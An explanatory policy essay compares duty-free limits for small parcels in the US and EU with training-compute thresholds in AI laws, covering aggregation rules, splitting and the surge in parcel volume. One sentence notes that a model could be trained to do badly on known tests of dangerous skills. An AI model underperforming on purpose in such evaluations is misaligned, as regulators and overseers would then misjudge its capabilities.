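# Duty-free limits for small parcels and compute thresholds in AI law: the effects of growing volume and splitting

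## Why laws exempt small imports and small AI models

Many laws apply only above a set amount. The United States and the European Union long let imports below a certain value enter free of duty, the tax on imported goods. Lawyers call such a rule a de minimis exemption, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Since 2023, governments have set a similar threshold for artificial intelligence. Developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation must meet extra requirements to report on it, test it and secure it. Billions of small parcels overwhelmed the two import exemptions, and both governments have since suspended or abolished them. Whether the AI threshold can fail in the same way depends partly on why lawmakers set each threshold.

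### The cost of collecting a small debt

Importers clear goods into a country by making a customs entry, a declaration of what the goods are and what they are worth. American law has a formal entry, with the most paperwork and the highest fees, and an informal entry for goods worth less than $2,500. Even the informal entry requires the country of origin, the names and addresses of the shipper and recipient, a description, the quantity, the weight and the value. Under the de minimis exemption, an importer only had to present the bill of lading (the carrier's record of the shipment) or a manifest listing it, and a mailed parcel could enter with no form.

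The United States originally exempted small imports to save paperwork. Customs duties were usually the largest source of federal revenue until 1913, and the Treasury worried about spending more on collection than it took in. Local officers habitually waived small sums, a practice that the Treasury's own general counsel conceded "may be of doubtful validity". Congress made it lawful in 1938 by adding Section 321 to the Tariff Act of 1930. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025), a history of the provision written for Congress, gives the first limits as $5 a day for a traveler's own goods and $1 per person per day for everything else. Chapman Rose, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, explained in 1953 that Customs should not be "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents."

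That reasoning fits in one line. Let v be the value of a parcel, t the rate of duty and c the cost of collecting the duty on that parcel. The government should exempt the parcel when

c > t × v

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed the customs service in 1948 and put the cost of handling one mail parcel at $1.59. At an illustrative duty of 20 percent, a $5 parcel brings in $1.00, so collecting the duty leaves the government 59 cents worse off. The break-even value is the handling cost divided by the duty rate, here $7.95, and the government gains by collecting duty only on parcels worth more than that. Doubling the duty to 40 percent would lower the break-even value to just under $4, and cheaper processing would lower it too. A limit that collection costs justify in one decade may therefore not be justified in the next, even if the statute stays the same.

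Officials never applied the test exactly. McKinsey recommended a limit of $10, provided the duty and taxes on the item did not exceed $3, although a parcel owing $3 would have brought in $1.41 more than it cost to handle. The legal test was only whether the expense was "disproportionate", which left room for rounding, and an exemption can save money overall while losing a little on some parcels. When Congress raised the general limit to $5 in 1978, it had an estimate that the higher Section 321 limits would give up $4 million in revenue and save $7 million in collection costs.

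The early exemption also depended on an officer's judgment. At a hearing on the 1938 law, a congressman asked about a traveler returning from Canada with $4.75 worth of English china. The general counsel answered that the exemption would depend on the collector, who would refuse it if the man was crossing daily and selling the china. Collectors kept card indexes to help them spot such people. In 1993 Congress changed the limit from a maximum to a minimum, so the Treasury had to exempt goods up to at least $200, though it could still make exceptions.

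One objection to the test dates from the first attempts to raise the limit. At a Senate hearing in 1952, Senator Robert Kerr pointed out that catching a petty thief often costs more than the thing he stole, yet nobody proposes to repeal the law against theft for that reason. Duties also protect domestic producers, and an entry gives inspectors a chance to stop goods that should not come in. American plant nurseries told the same hearing that a flood of small duty-free packages would carry pests past the agricultural inspectors. If such benefits make the entry worth a further amount b, the government should exempt a parcel only when c > t × v + b, and b can be large even when v is small.

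By 2015 the exemption was no longer based mainly on the collection-cost test. Congress raised the limit to $800 that year, although inflation alone would have raised the original $1 to only about $17, and it justified the increase by the benefits to businesses and consumers. The Congressional Budget Office expected the change to cost the government $153 million over ten years, whereas estimates for earlier increases had outlined savings. By 2024 the exemption also treated low value as a sign of low risk, although nobody had chosen value for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service also records that Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, complained that year that the exemption rested on a "false premise that low value means low risk."

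### Counting the work of training

Compute thresholds serve mainly as a proxy for danger. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

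Training compute is a total number of operations, but it is easy to confuse with a speed because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, so a chip's rating would correspond to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the main academic case for regulating by this measure, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

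Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For most language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service that happens to share its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, explain where the six comes from. When the model processes a token and makes its prediction, it performs roughly two operations for each parameter. Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

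6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The EU's threshold for its stricter obligations is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much.

The formula works well for large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent lower than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should count only the parameters in use.

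Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the European Commission's guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved, that makes about 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is wide enough that a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, for a model that used slightly more than 10²⁵.

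Erben and colleagues estimate that language-model training usually runs at between 20 and 60 percent of a chip's top speed. At 40 percent, a single A100 would need about 2,500 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so developers train on a cluster, a group of chips connected to work on one task. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000.

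### Why lawmakers chose compute

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal obligation applies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set one at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. Lawmakers wanted to single out models able to do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, but they had no direct way to measure that ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to draw scrutiny and what can be measured. It also cautions that most risks vary continuously, while any threshold divides them at a single point.

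A major advantage of compute is that it can be estimated before a model is trained. A developer has to plan a large training run and set chips aside for it, and the formula uses only two numbers from that plan. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins (pre-training is the first and usually by far the largest stage). Tests of a model's abilities can be run only once the model exists. They are also easier to game, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of a dangerous skill.

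Outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much compute a developer used, roughly as someone could open a parcel to check its contents. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate the size of a customer's training run without seeing the model's design or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, finds that existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

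There is decent but rough evidence that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual improvement. Whether or not they are right, a regulator could not have predicted the models' arithmetic skill from the compute figure.

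A compute threshold can also miss capable or dangerous models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little training compute compared with the largest language models, and some biology models could be dangerous at that scale. Further work on a trained model can also improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. Heim and Koessler accept most of this and conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter", with closer tests deciding what a developer must then do. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes every regime for attaching no obligations to the compute a model uses after training, but it too keeps the threshold as a first screen.

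Another reason for a high compute threshold was that large training runs are expensive, so the threshold would exempt universities and small firms and cover companies that can afford to comply.

### A known debt and a guess

A customs officer who lets a $5 parcel in duty-free knows exactly how much the government gives up, because the tariff sets the duty at $1.00. The officer waives the duty because it is small. An AI regulator treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a clue to whether the model deserves a closer look, and there is no debt to waive.

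A test like the one for customs could exempt an AI model when examining it would cost more than the probability that it is dangerous multiplied by the harm an examination would prevent. No law puts it that way, and nobody can confidently estimate that probability or harm. Laws use training compute in place of these estimates. Administrative cost still matters, and Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, partly because a regulator can examine only so many. The value limit caps the revenue lost on any one honestly declared parcel, but a compute threshold does not limit the harm a model below it might do.

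Four things can weaken either kind of threshold. Growing volume and changes in what the measured quantity means can do so even when everyone obeys the law. Splitting and false declaration require someone who wants to stay under the threshold.

Volume here means growth in the number of parcels or models a rule has to sort. Waiving $1 of duty on one parcel is trivial, but waiving it on a billion parcels costs $1 billion. With AI models, the growth is in the number above the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

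The meaning of a legal limit can change even if the number stays the same. By 1978 it took $4.63 to buy what $1 had bought in 1938, so the old $1 limit exempted much less than Congress had intended. A compute threshold changes in meaning as better training methods produce more capable models with the same 10²⁵ operations.

Splitting means dividing an order or a training effort into parts that each fall below the threshold. A seller might send a $1,000 order as two $500 parcels, or a developer might break one training effort into several, and every reported figure may be accurate. A false declaration misstates the figure itself. An importer might declare a $200 parcel as worth $20, which customs officers call undervaluation, or a developer might report fewer operations than its chips performed.

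## What each threshold counts

An importer gains nothing by splitting an order if customs officers add the parcels together before comparing them with the limit. Whether they do depends on the threshold's unit of account, which is what officials measure against the limit. This unit could be a parcel, everything one person imports in a day, an AI model, a cluster of chips or a whole company. Some laws also have an aggregation rule, under which officials add certain parts together before measuring. The American and European import exemptions had different units, so an order subject to duty under one could enter duty-free under the other.

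### The American limit: one person's imports in a day

The American exemption, Section 321, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Administrative exemptions*, sets an $800 limit on the combined value of articles "imported by one person on one day", rather than on each parcel. Value means the fair retail price in the country of shipment, so a jacket shipped from China that sells for $700 in shops there counts as $700, regardless of its price in American shops.

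Congress also tried to stop people from spreading one purchase over several days. Another clause withholds the exemption when goods from "a single order or contract" are sent in separate lots "to secure the benefit" of it. *Request for Internal Advice; Duty-Free Informal Entry of Shipments* (2020), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling on goods bound for Amazon warehouses, quotes the matching regulation. Under it, a port director admitted a qualifying shipment duty-free unless there was reason to believe that someone had divided an order for the express purpose of avoiding duty or another law. Because purpose was part of the test, a shop that sent a $1,000 order in two boxes because one item was out of stock had not broken the clause. If the boxes arrived on different days, the daily cap did not block the exemption either.

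In the ruling, Customs and Border Protection also decided that the "one person" is the owner or purchaser of the goods, and that the consignee (the party receiving them) counts only if the papers name neither. The case began in August 2017, when officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport refused 155 small air shipments. Foreign sellers had addressed the goods to themselves, in care of Amazon, to stock a warehouse for later sale. Each shipment had its own waybill and was worth less than $800, but several sellers had sent two on the same day. One seller's pair was worth $799 and $204, or $1,003 together. The agency upheld the refusal for the sellers whose shipments came to more than $800. If the papers had left out the owners, Amazon would have been the one person, and all 155 shipments would have shared a single $800 allowance.

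How much a seller could ship duty-free thus depended on whether the goods were sold before or after they were shipped. A seller who sent 100 unsold lamps worth $50 each to an American warehouse in one day had imported $5,000 of goods as one person, and owed duty. If the same seller first sold the lamps to 100 Americans and then mailed one to each, each buyer counted as the importer of a single $50 lamp, and nobody owed duty.

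Detroit Axle, an importer of Chinese-made auto parts, relied heavily on selling goods before bringing them into the United States. According to TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump's Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption* (2026), it shipped individual customers' orders from a distribution center in Juárez, Mexico, and arranged the shipments to fit within the $800 exemption. The company sued when President Trump suspended the exemption, and the Court of International Trade ruled against it on August 13, 2026.

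By then U.S. Customs and Border Protection had also put the suspension into its own regulations. Its *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026) took effect on June 24 for goods arriving by any route except the mail, which a companion rule covers. Congress has repealed the exemption, effective July 1, 2027. Choudhury (2026) reported in *US delays small imports rule that raised alarm over prescription drug costs* that the agency had postponed its new entry process for mail to January 20, 2027. The suspension leaves in place separate allowances of $100 for most gifts and $200 for goods that travelers bring with them.

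### The European limit: one consignment

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/382* (2026) abolished the EU's duty relief for goods sent directly from outside the Union in consignments with a total intrinsic value of up to €150. The relief had no daily cap.

Intrinsic value is the price of the goods alone, excluding tax and any transport and insurance that the invoice lists separately. The European Commission's *Importation and Exportation of Low Value Consignments* (2020), a guide for customs officers and traders, gives the example of a €140 coat with a separate €15 delivery charge. The customer pays €186 including VAT, but the intrinsic value is €140, so the coat is free of duty. A seller who quoted a single price of €155 including delivery would lose the exemption on the same coat.

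The 2020 guide defined a consignment as whatever one sender dispatched at the same time to one recipient under one transport contract. Two orders that the seller shipped separately were two consignments, even if they arrived on the same day. Two halves of a single order were also two consignments if the seller dispatched them separately, which is the case that Congress had tried to exclude. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that officers must consider each consignment in a grouped shipment separately, so a container holding 10,000 addressed parcels held 10,000 consignments.

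European officers had some power against splitting through their general right to inspect. Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, tells traders that officers may check whether someone has split an order artificially to escape duty, and charge the duty if so. The American clause referred explicitly to the order, whereas a European officer had to start from separate consignments and show that the separation was artificial.

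Since July 1, 2026, a flat duty of €3 per item has replaced the relief for most consumer parcels worth up to €150. It is due to run until July 1, 2028. The European Commission's updated *Importation and Exportation of Low Value Consignments* (2026) defines an item as one or more goods in a consignment that share a tariff classification, a description and, where the form asks for it, an origin. In practice, an item is a line on the customs form. Five identical bicycle parts from China count as one item, so the duty is €3. A sixth from Thailand counts as a second item on the full form, which asks for origin.

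The choice of form can therefore change the duty owed. In one of the Commission's examples, a €140 parcel contains three women's suits made of different fibers. The short form uses a six-digit product code that covers all three suits, so the duty is €3. The full form uses ten-digit codes that differ by fiber, so the duty is €9. Whoever files the declaration can usually choose either form.

### AI laws: one model, and sometimes its developer

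Most AI laws apply their thresholds to individual models. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in this category, and the Commission may add a model below it. Customs law had no equivalent flexibility in its value limit, so an importer could not argue that a $900 parcel should enter duty-free because it was harmless.

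The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which appears only in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission normally treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by the developer. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more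 than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is someone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, according to the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. A large company therefore cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

The European threshold in Article 51 counts only floating-point operations, while the Californian one also counts integer (whole-number) operations. This difference has had little practical effect so far because developers now train almost entirely in floating point.

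The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, originally covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, valued at published cloud prices. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this with California's two tests, 10²⁶ operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

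Federal law may replace these state thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a developer's proposal to copy the California and New York laws, along with a similar Illinois measure, into federal law and then bar states from keeping their own.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems, which may contain more than a model. The act's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Other criteria, such as the system's risk, also apply.

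The revoked Executive Order 14110 had thresholds for both models and clusters. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, provided that its machines stood in a single data center and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. This second threshold measured speed. It corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their usual 16-bit rating. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations:

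10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster owner thus had to report the means of training a very large model, even if nobody had yet trained one.

### The proposals of 2026

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's counting rule closely follows California's, but it ranks companies differently. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year, and very large ones would also need assessments by a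 federally licensed body.

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. A developer that had raised and spent $12 billion but had not yet sold anything would fall into neither tier, even if it had trained the world's most powerful model. The bill's definition of an affiliate also covers control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent controls directly. California's wording avoids this problem, and Congress could easily adopt it.

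Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to two House committees on July 23.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's. A separate bipartisan bill would cover models that cost $100 million or more to train, as James (2026) reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow such a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Training cost is harder to define than the number of operations because someone has to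 decide whether to include failed runs, salaries and data.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has no fixed compute threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would define a frontier model by its capabilities, and a system combining several models could qualify as a whole. Developers would therefore gain nothing by splitting computation among several models, but officials would need a reliable test of capability, which lawmakers lacked when they chose compute thresholds.

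| Rule | Quantity | Unit of account | Aggregation rule | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 321 | $800, retail value in country of shipment | One person's imports in a day | Adds one person's shipments that day; no exemption for one order deliberately sent in lots | Duty and a customs entry | Suspended; repeal takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| EU duty relief | €150, intrinsic value | Consignment | None across consignments, though officers may check for artificial splitting | Ordinary duty | Abolished July 1, 2026; €3 per item for most consumer parcels until July 1, 2028 |
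| EU guidelines, lower threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Model | Cumulative training compute | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model | Cumulative training compute | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million annual revenue for heavier duties | Model, then company | Original training plus developer's fine-tuning; affiliates' revenue | Release and incident reports; safety plan for large developers | In force |
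| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million annual revenue for heavier duties | Model, then company | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea's decree | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | AI system | Cumulative training compute | Risk assessment and monitoring | In force |
| US Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biology | Model | Computation used in training | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
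| US Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Cluster in one data center | Machines on the same fast network | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; revenue and spending tiers | Model, then company | Original training plus developer's fine-tuning; affiliates' revenue and spending | Safety plan and audit; licensed assessors for the largest | In House committees |
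| Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ operations | Model | One model's training | Federal safety duties | Draft, circulated in Congress |
| Shutdown bill | $100 million training cost | Model | One model's training cost | Federal power to slow or shut down the model | Proposed July 2026 |

### Three hard cases

If a customer in Ohio bought a $500 coat and a $500 pair of boots in separate orders, and both parcels arrived on the same day, the customer had imported $1,000 of goods under the American rule, and both parcels needed an ordinary customs entry. A customer in Lyon who placed two €100 orders would have owed no duty, because the parcels were separate consignments. If the seller had packed both orders in one box to save on postage, they would have been a single €200 consignment, and duty would have been due.

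The American rule was stricter, but officers could apply it only if they knew who was buying. U.S. Customs and Border Protection admits that the cargo lists it relied on often did not adequately identify the final recipient. An officer who cannot tell that two parcels have the same buyer has no reason to add their values together, so in practice each parcel gets its own $800 exemption.

If a developer trains one model in two data centers and each performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above every compute threshold for models in the table. None of those thresholds depends on where the chips are, and the AI Act applies to a model offered in the EU even if all the training took place elsewhere. On this point the compute thresholds are stricter than the European parcel limit, under which two halves of one order counted separately.

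Order 14110's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would have given a different result. If each of the two data centers could perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, the owner would have had no cluster to report, although their combined capacity exceeded the threshold by a fifth. The developer would still have had to report the model.

If a company with $50 billion in revenue trains ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, the total is nine times the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, but no single model crosses it. The company's revenue does not change the result, because SB 53 applies its revenue test only to those who have already developed a model above the threshold. The spending tiers in the FRONTIER Act work the same way. Both tests determine how much a covered developer must do, but neither can bring a developer under the law on its own.

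In Europe, all ten models would be well above 10²⁵. A company trying to stay below that threshold could instead train ten at 9 × 10²⁴. It would have to provide the basic documentation for each but would avoid the stricter duties, unless the Commission designated a model on other grounds. American customs officers would have added up ten parcels that one person imported in a day, but the AI laws have no general rule for adding up one company's models.

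Order 14110's cluster threshold came closest to covering this company because it applied regardless of how many models the chips trained. At 40 percent of top speed, a cluster at that threshold would have needed about 260 days to train all ten models at 9 × 10²⁵ operations each. Finishing sooner in one data center at that efficiency would have required a larger cluster, which the company would have had to report. If the company could wait a year, it could have used a cluster with a top speed of about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would not have had to report anything.

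## How parcel volume ended the American and European exemptions

U.S. customs processed 139 million parcels under the American exemption in 2015 and 1.36 billion in fiscal 2024. In the European Union, the number of parcels worth less than €150 reached 4.6 billion in 2024. Some senders cheated to stay under the limits, but growth on this scale would have changed the exemptions' cost even if every sender had been honest.

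### From $1 to $800

In 1951 the US Treasury asked Congress to raise the original $1 duty-free limit to as much as $10. Representative John Byrnes asked whether foreign firms would build a mail-order business on goods worth less than that. Philip Nichols, a Treasury lawyer, conceded that they might, for instance in European woolens, but said the Treasury would then use its legal power to lower the limit. The following year a jewelers' trade group showed the Senate advertisements that British companies had placed in the *New York Times* and *Life*. The group predicted that such sales would multiply once sellers could promise "duty free on shipments up to $10". According to the Congressional Research Service, no senator at the hearing spoke in favor of the increase, and the limit stayed at $1 until 1978.

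The 1978 increase to $5 only kept pace with inflation, but in 1993 Congress raised the limit to $200, although inflation since 1978 would have justified about $11. Because $200 was now the minimum, the Treasury could no longer do what Nichols had promised and lower the limit in response to a mail-order boom. It could still make exceptions, but only to protect revenue, to prevent unlawful imports or to serve the law's original purpose.

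By then the United States had begun to treat such exemptions as a way to ease trade and was urging other countries to adopt them. In the law that raised the limit to $800, which took effect in 2016, Congress told American negotiators to seek "commercially meaningful" exemptions abroad. The $800 limit also had defenders that the $1 limit would probably have lacked. When the U.S. Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, tried to reopen the issue in 2019, 130 members of the House wrote to oppose any reduction, saying the limit had wide support among manufacturers, retailers and delivery companies.

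### Ten times as many parcels

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) gives a figure of 139 million parcels for 2015, and the Congressional Research Service gives 153 million. *The Value of De Minimis Imports* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2024), the main economic study of the exemption, uses the customs agency's records and reports 138.9 million for 2015, 224 million for 2016 and 332 million for 2017.

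The table continues their series to 2023. For 2024, the parcel count comes from the customs agency and the total value from the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. The table starts in 2018 because values from the early years look unreliable (the 2012 values imply an average of 45 cents a parcel).

| Year | Exempt parcels (millions) | Total value ($ billions) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 411 | 29.2 | $71 |
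| 2019 | 503 | 56.2 | $112 |
| 2020 | 637 | 67.0 | $105 |
| 2021 | 772 | 43.5 | $56 |
| 2022 | 685 | 46.5 | $68 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 54.5 | $54 |
| 2024 | 1,360 | 64.6 | $47 |

From 2020 to 2024 the number of parcels more than doubled, while their total value fell slightly. Customs officers' work depends mostly on the number of parcels, since a $47 parcel takes about as long to check as a $105 one. By 2024 roughly four million exempt parcels arrived every day. The agency handled 39 million formal entries in 2023, although a single formal entry can cover a container holding thousands of items.

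Parcel volume grew later and faster in Europe. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report 2.3 billion parcels below the €150 limit in 2023, more than double the number for 2022. The number doubled again in 2024 to 4.6 billion, or more than 12 million a day, according to the European Commission count given in the Council of the EU's *EU action on the influx of small parcels*. Of the 2024 parcels, 91 percent came from China.

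### Why the number grew

Online platforms let sellers in China deal directly with foreign shoppers and mail each order separately, without needing an importer or a local warehouse. A congressional committee found that two of these platforms, Shein and Temu, accounted for about 30 percent of exempt American imports. In Europe, the number of parcels more than quadrupled in two years while the limit stayed at €150, which suggests that this way of selling can produce a surge without any change in the law.

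The higher American limit probably contributed, since the number of parcels rose by 61 percent in 2016, the year it took effect, and by 48 percent in 2017. But at least 73 percent of the exempt parcels in 2023 were within the old $200 limit, going by their declared values, which were sometimes false. The average declared value of all exempt parcels that year was $54, and it would have been higher if more than 27 percent had been declared at $200 or more, even if the rest had been declared at zero.

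The limit clearly changed how sellers of more expensive goods behaved. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal compared parcels bound for the United States before and after the change in March 2016 with parcels bound for other rich countries. After the change, parcels bound for the United States clustered just below $800, and the number just above it dropped by 24 percent. A seller who would otherwise have charged $830 could do better by charging $800, because the buyer would then avoid the duty and the paperwork. The pattern persisted when the economists looked only at single-item parcels, so splitting cannot fully explain it.

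In 2019 the customs agency also introduced a simplified electronic entry called Entry Type 86. Filers had to supply more information than before, including a ten-digit product code. In return, parcels cleared faster, and some goods regulated by other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could use the exemption for the first time. Until 2024, filers could send the information as late as 15 days after a parcel arrived.

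The number of parcels entered under Entry Type 86 grew from 122 million in 2020 to 623 million in 2023, an increase of 501 million. The total number of exempt parcels grew by only 363 million, so many of the parcels under the new entry must have been moved from the older procedures. The new entry made the exemption easier to use, but it created less trade than its growth suggests.

Tariffs made the exemption more valuable. From 2018 the United States imposed extra duties of 10 to 25 percent on more than half of its imports from China, and parcels under the limit were exempt from them. On a $100 item subject to the 25 percent duty, the exemption saved the shopper $25.

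Deng, Li and Zhu (2024), in *"De Minimis" Trade is not Minimal*, tried to separate the effect of tariffs from the effect of lower shipping and clearance costs. No product-level records of exempt parcels existed, so they used the gap between Chinese export statistics and American import statistics. China counted these parcels as exports, but American product-level import statistics excluded them, so growth in the parcel trade changed the gap. They measured how much more the gap changed for products suited to parcels than for other products when new tariffs applied to both. They then fitted a model in which importers choose the cheaper of the two routes into the United States.

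They attribute more than three-quarters of the increase in exempt imports from China between 2016 and 2019 to a fall in the non-tariff costs of the exempt route relative to ordinary entry, leaving less than a quarter for tariffs. Their cost category does not separate the effects of the platforms, the higher limit and easier clearance, and the model assumes that relative costs were the same for every product. The data also end a few months after Entry Type 86 began, so the estimate may not hold for the later surge. Still, it fits the European experience, and together they make cheap direct selling the most likely main cause.

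### A few dollars on each parcel

The revenue at stake was small for each parcel and large overall:

$64.6 billion ÷ 1.36 billion parcels ≈ $47 per parcel

At an illustrative duty of 10 percent, the government gives up less than $5 on each parcel but about $6.5 billion on all of them. The total depends heavily on what the parcels contain. Excluding the extra tariffs on China, American duties averaged 1.3 percent across all imports in 2023, and at that rate the duty on an average parcel would be 61 cents. Duties on knitted clothing, however, averaged 17.9 percent, which would be $8.43 on a $47 parcel.

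Under the original collection-cost test, a large total does not by itself mean that the government should collect the duty. If collecting a $4.70 duty costs $6, the government loses $1.30 on one parcel and about $1.8 billion on 1.36 billion parcels. More parcels make the right decision more valuable, but they change which decision is right only if they also change the duty or the collection cost per parcel.

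Growing volume can lower the cost of collecting duty on each parcel. If a computer system for collecting duty costs $500 million a year to run, regardless of how many parcels it handles, that is $3.60 per parcel for the 139 million parcels of 2015 and 37 cents per parcel for the 1.36 billion of 2024. A system that would have been wasteful in 2015 could therefore pay for itself by 2024.

### How the collection-cost test reversed

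The original test also ignored the cost of processing an exempt parcel. By 2024 that cost was considerable. Under the older procedure, an officer had to review each parcel using the carrier's cargo record, which often described even the contents too vaguely. The exemption saves only the difference between the costs of an ordinary entry and an exempt one, so the government should keep it only when

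cost of an ordinary entry − cost of an exempt entry > duty owed

U.S. Customs and Border Protection argued in its June 2026 rule that both costs had changed in ways that weakened the case for the exemption. Importers could file ordinary entries electronically, software could check the information, and officials no longer had to handle paper checks. The agency called the cost of collecting duty on an electronic entry "negligible". Exempt parcels still took up officers' time and brought in no duty. If an exempt parcel costs more to process than a taxed one, the left side of the test is negative, and the exemption loses money even at a very low rate of duty.

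The argument is plausible, but the agency put no dollar figure on either cost. An industry group, the National Foreign Trade Council, had estimated that customs would need up to 22,000 more staff to handle the formerly exempt parcels, which contradicts the agency's assessment of "negligible".

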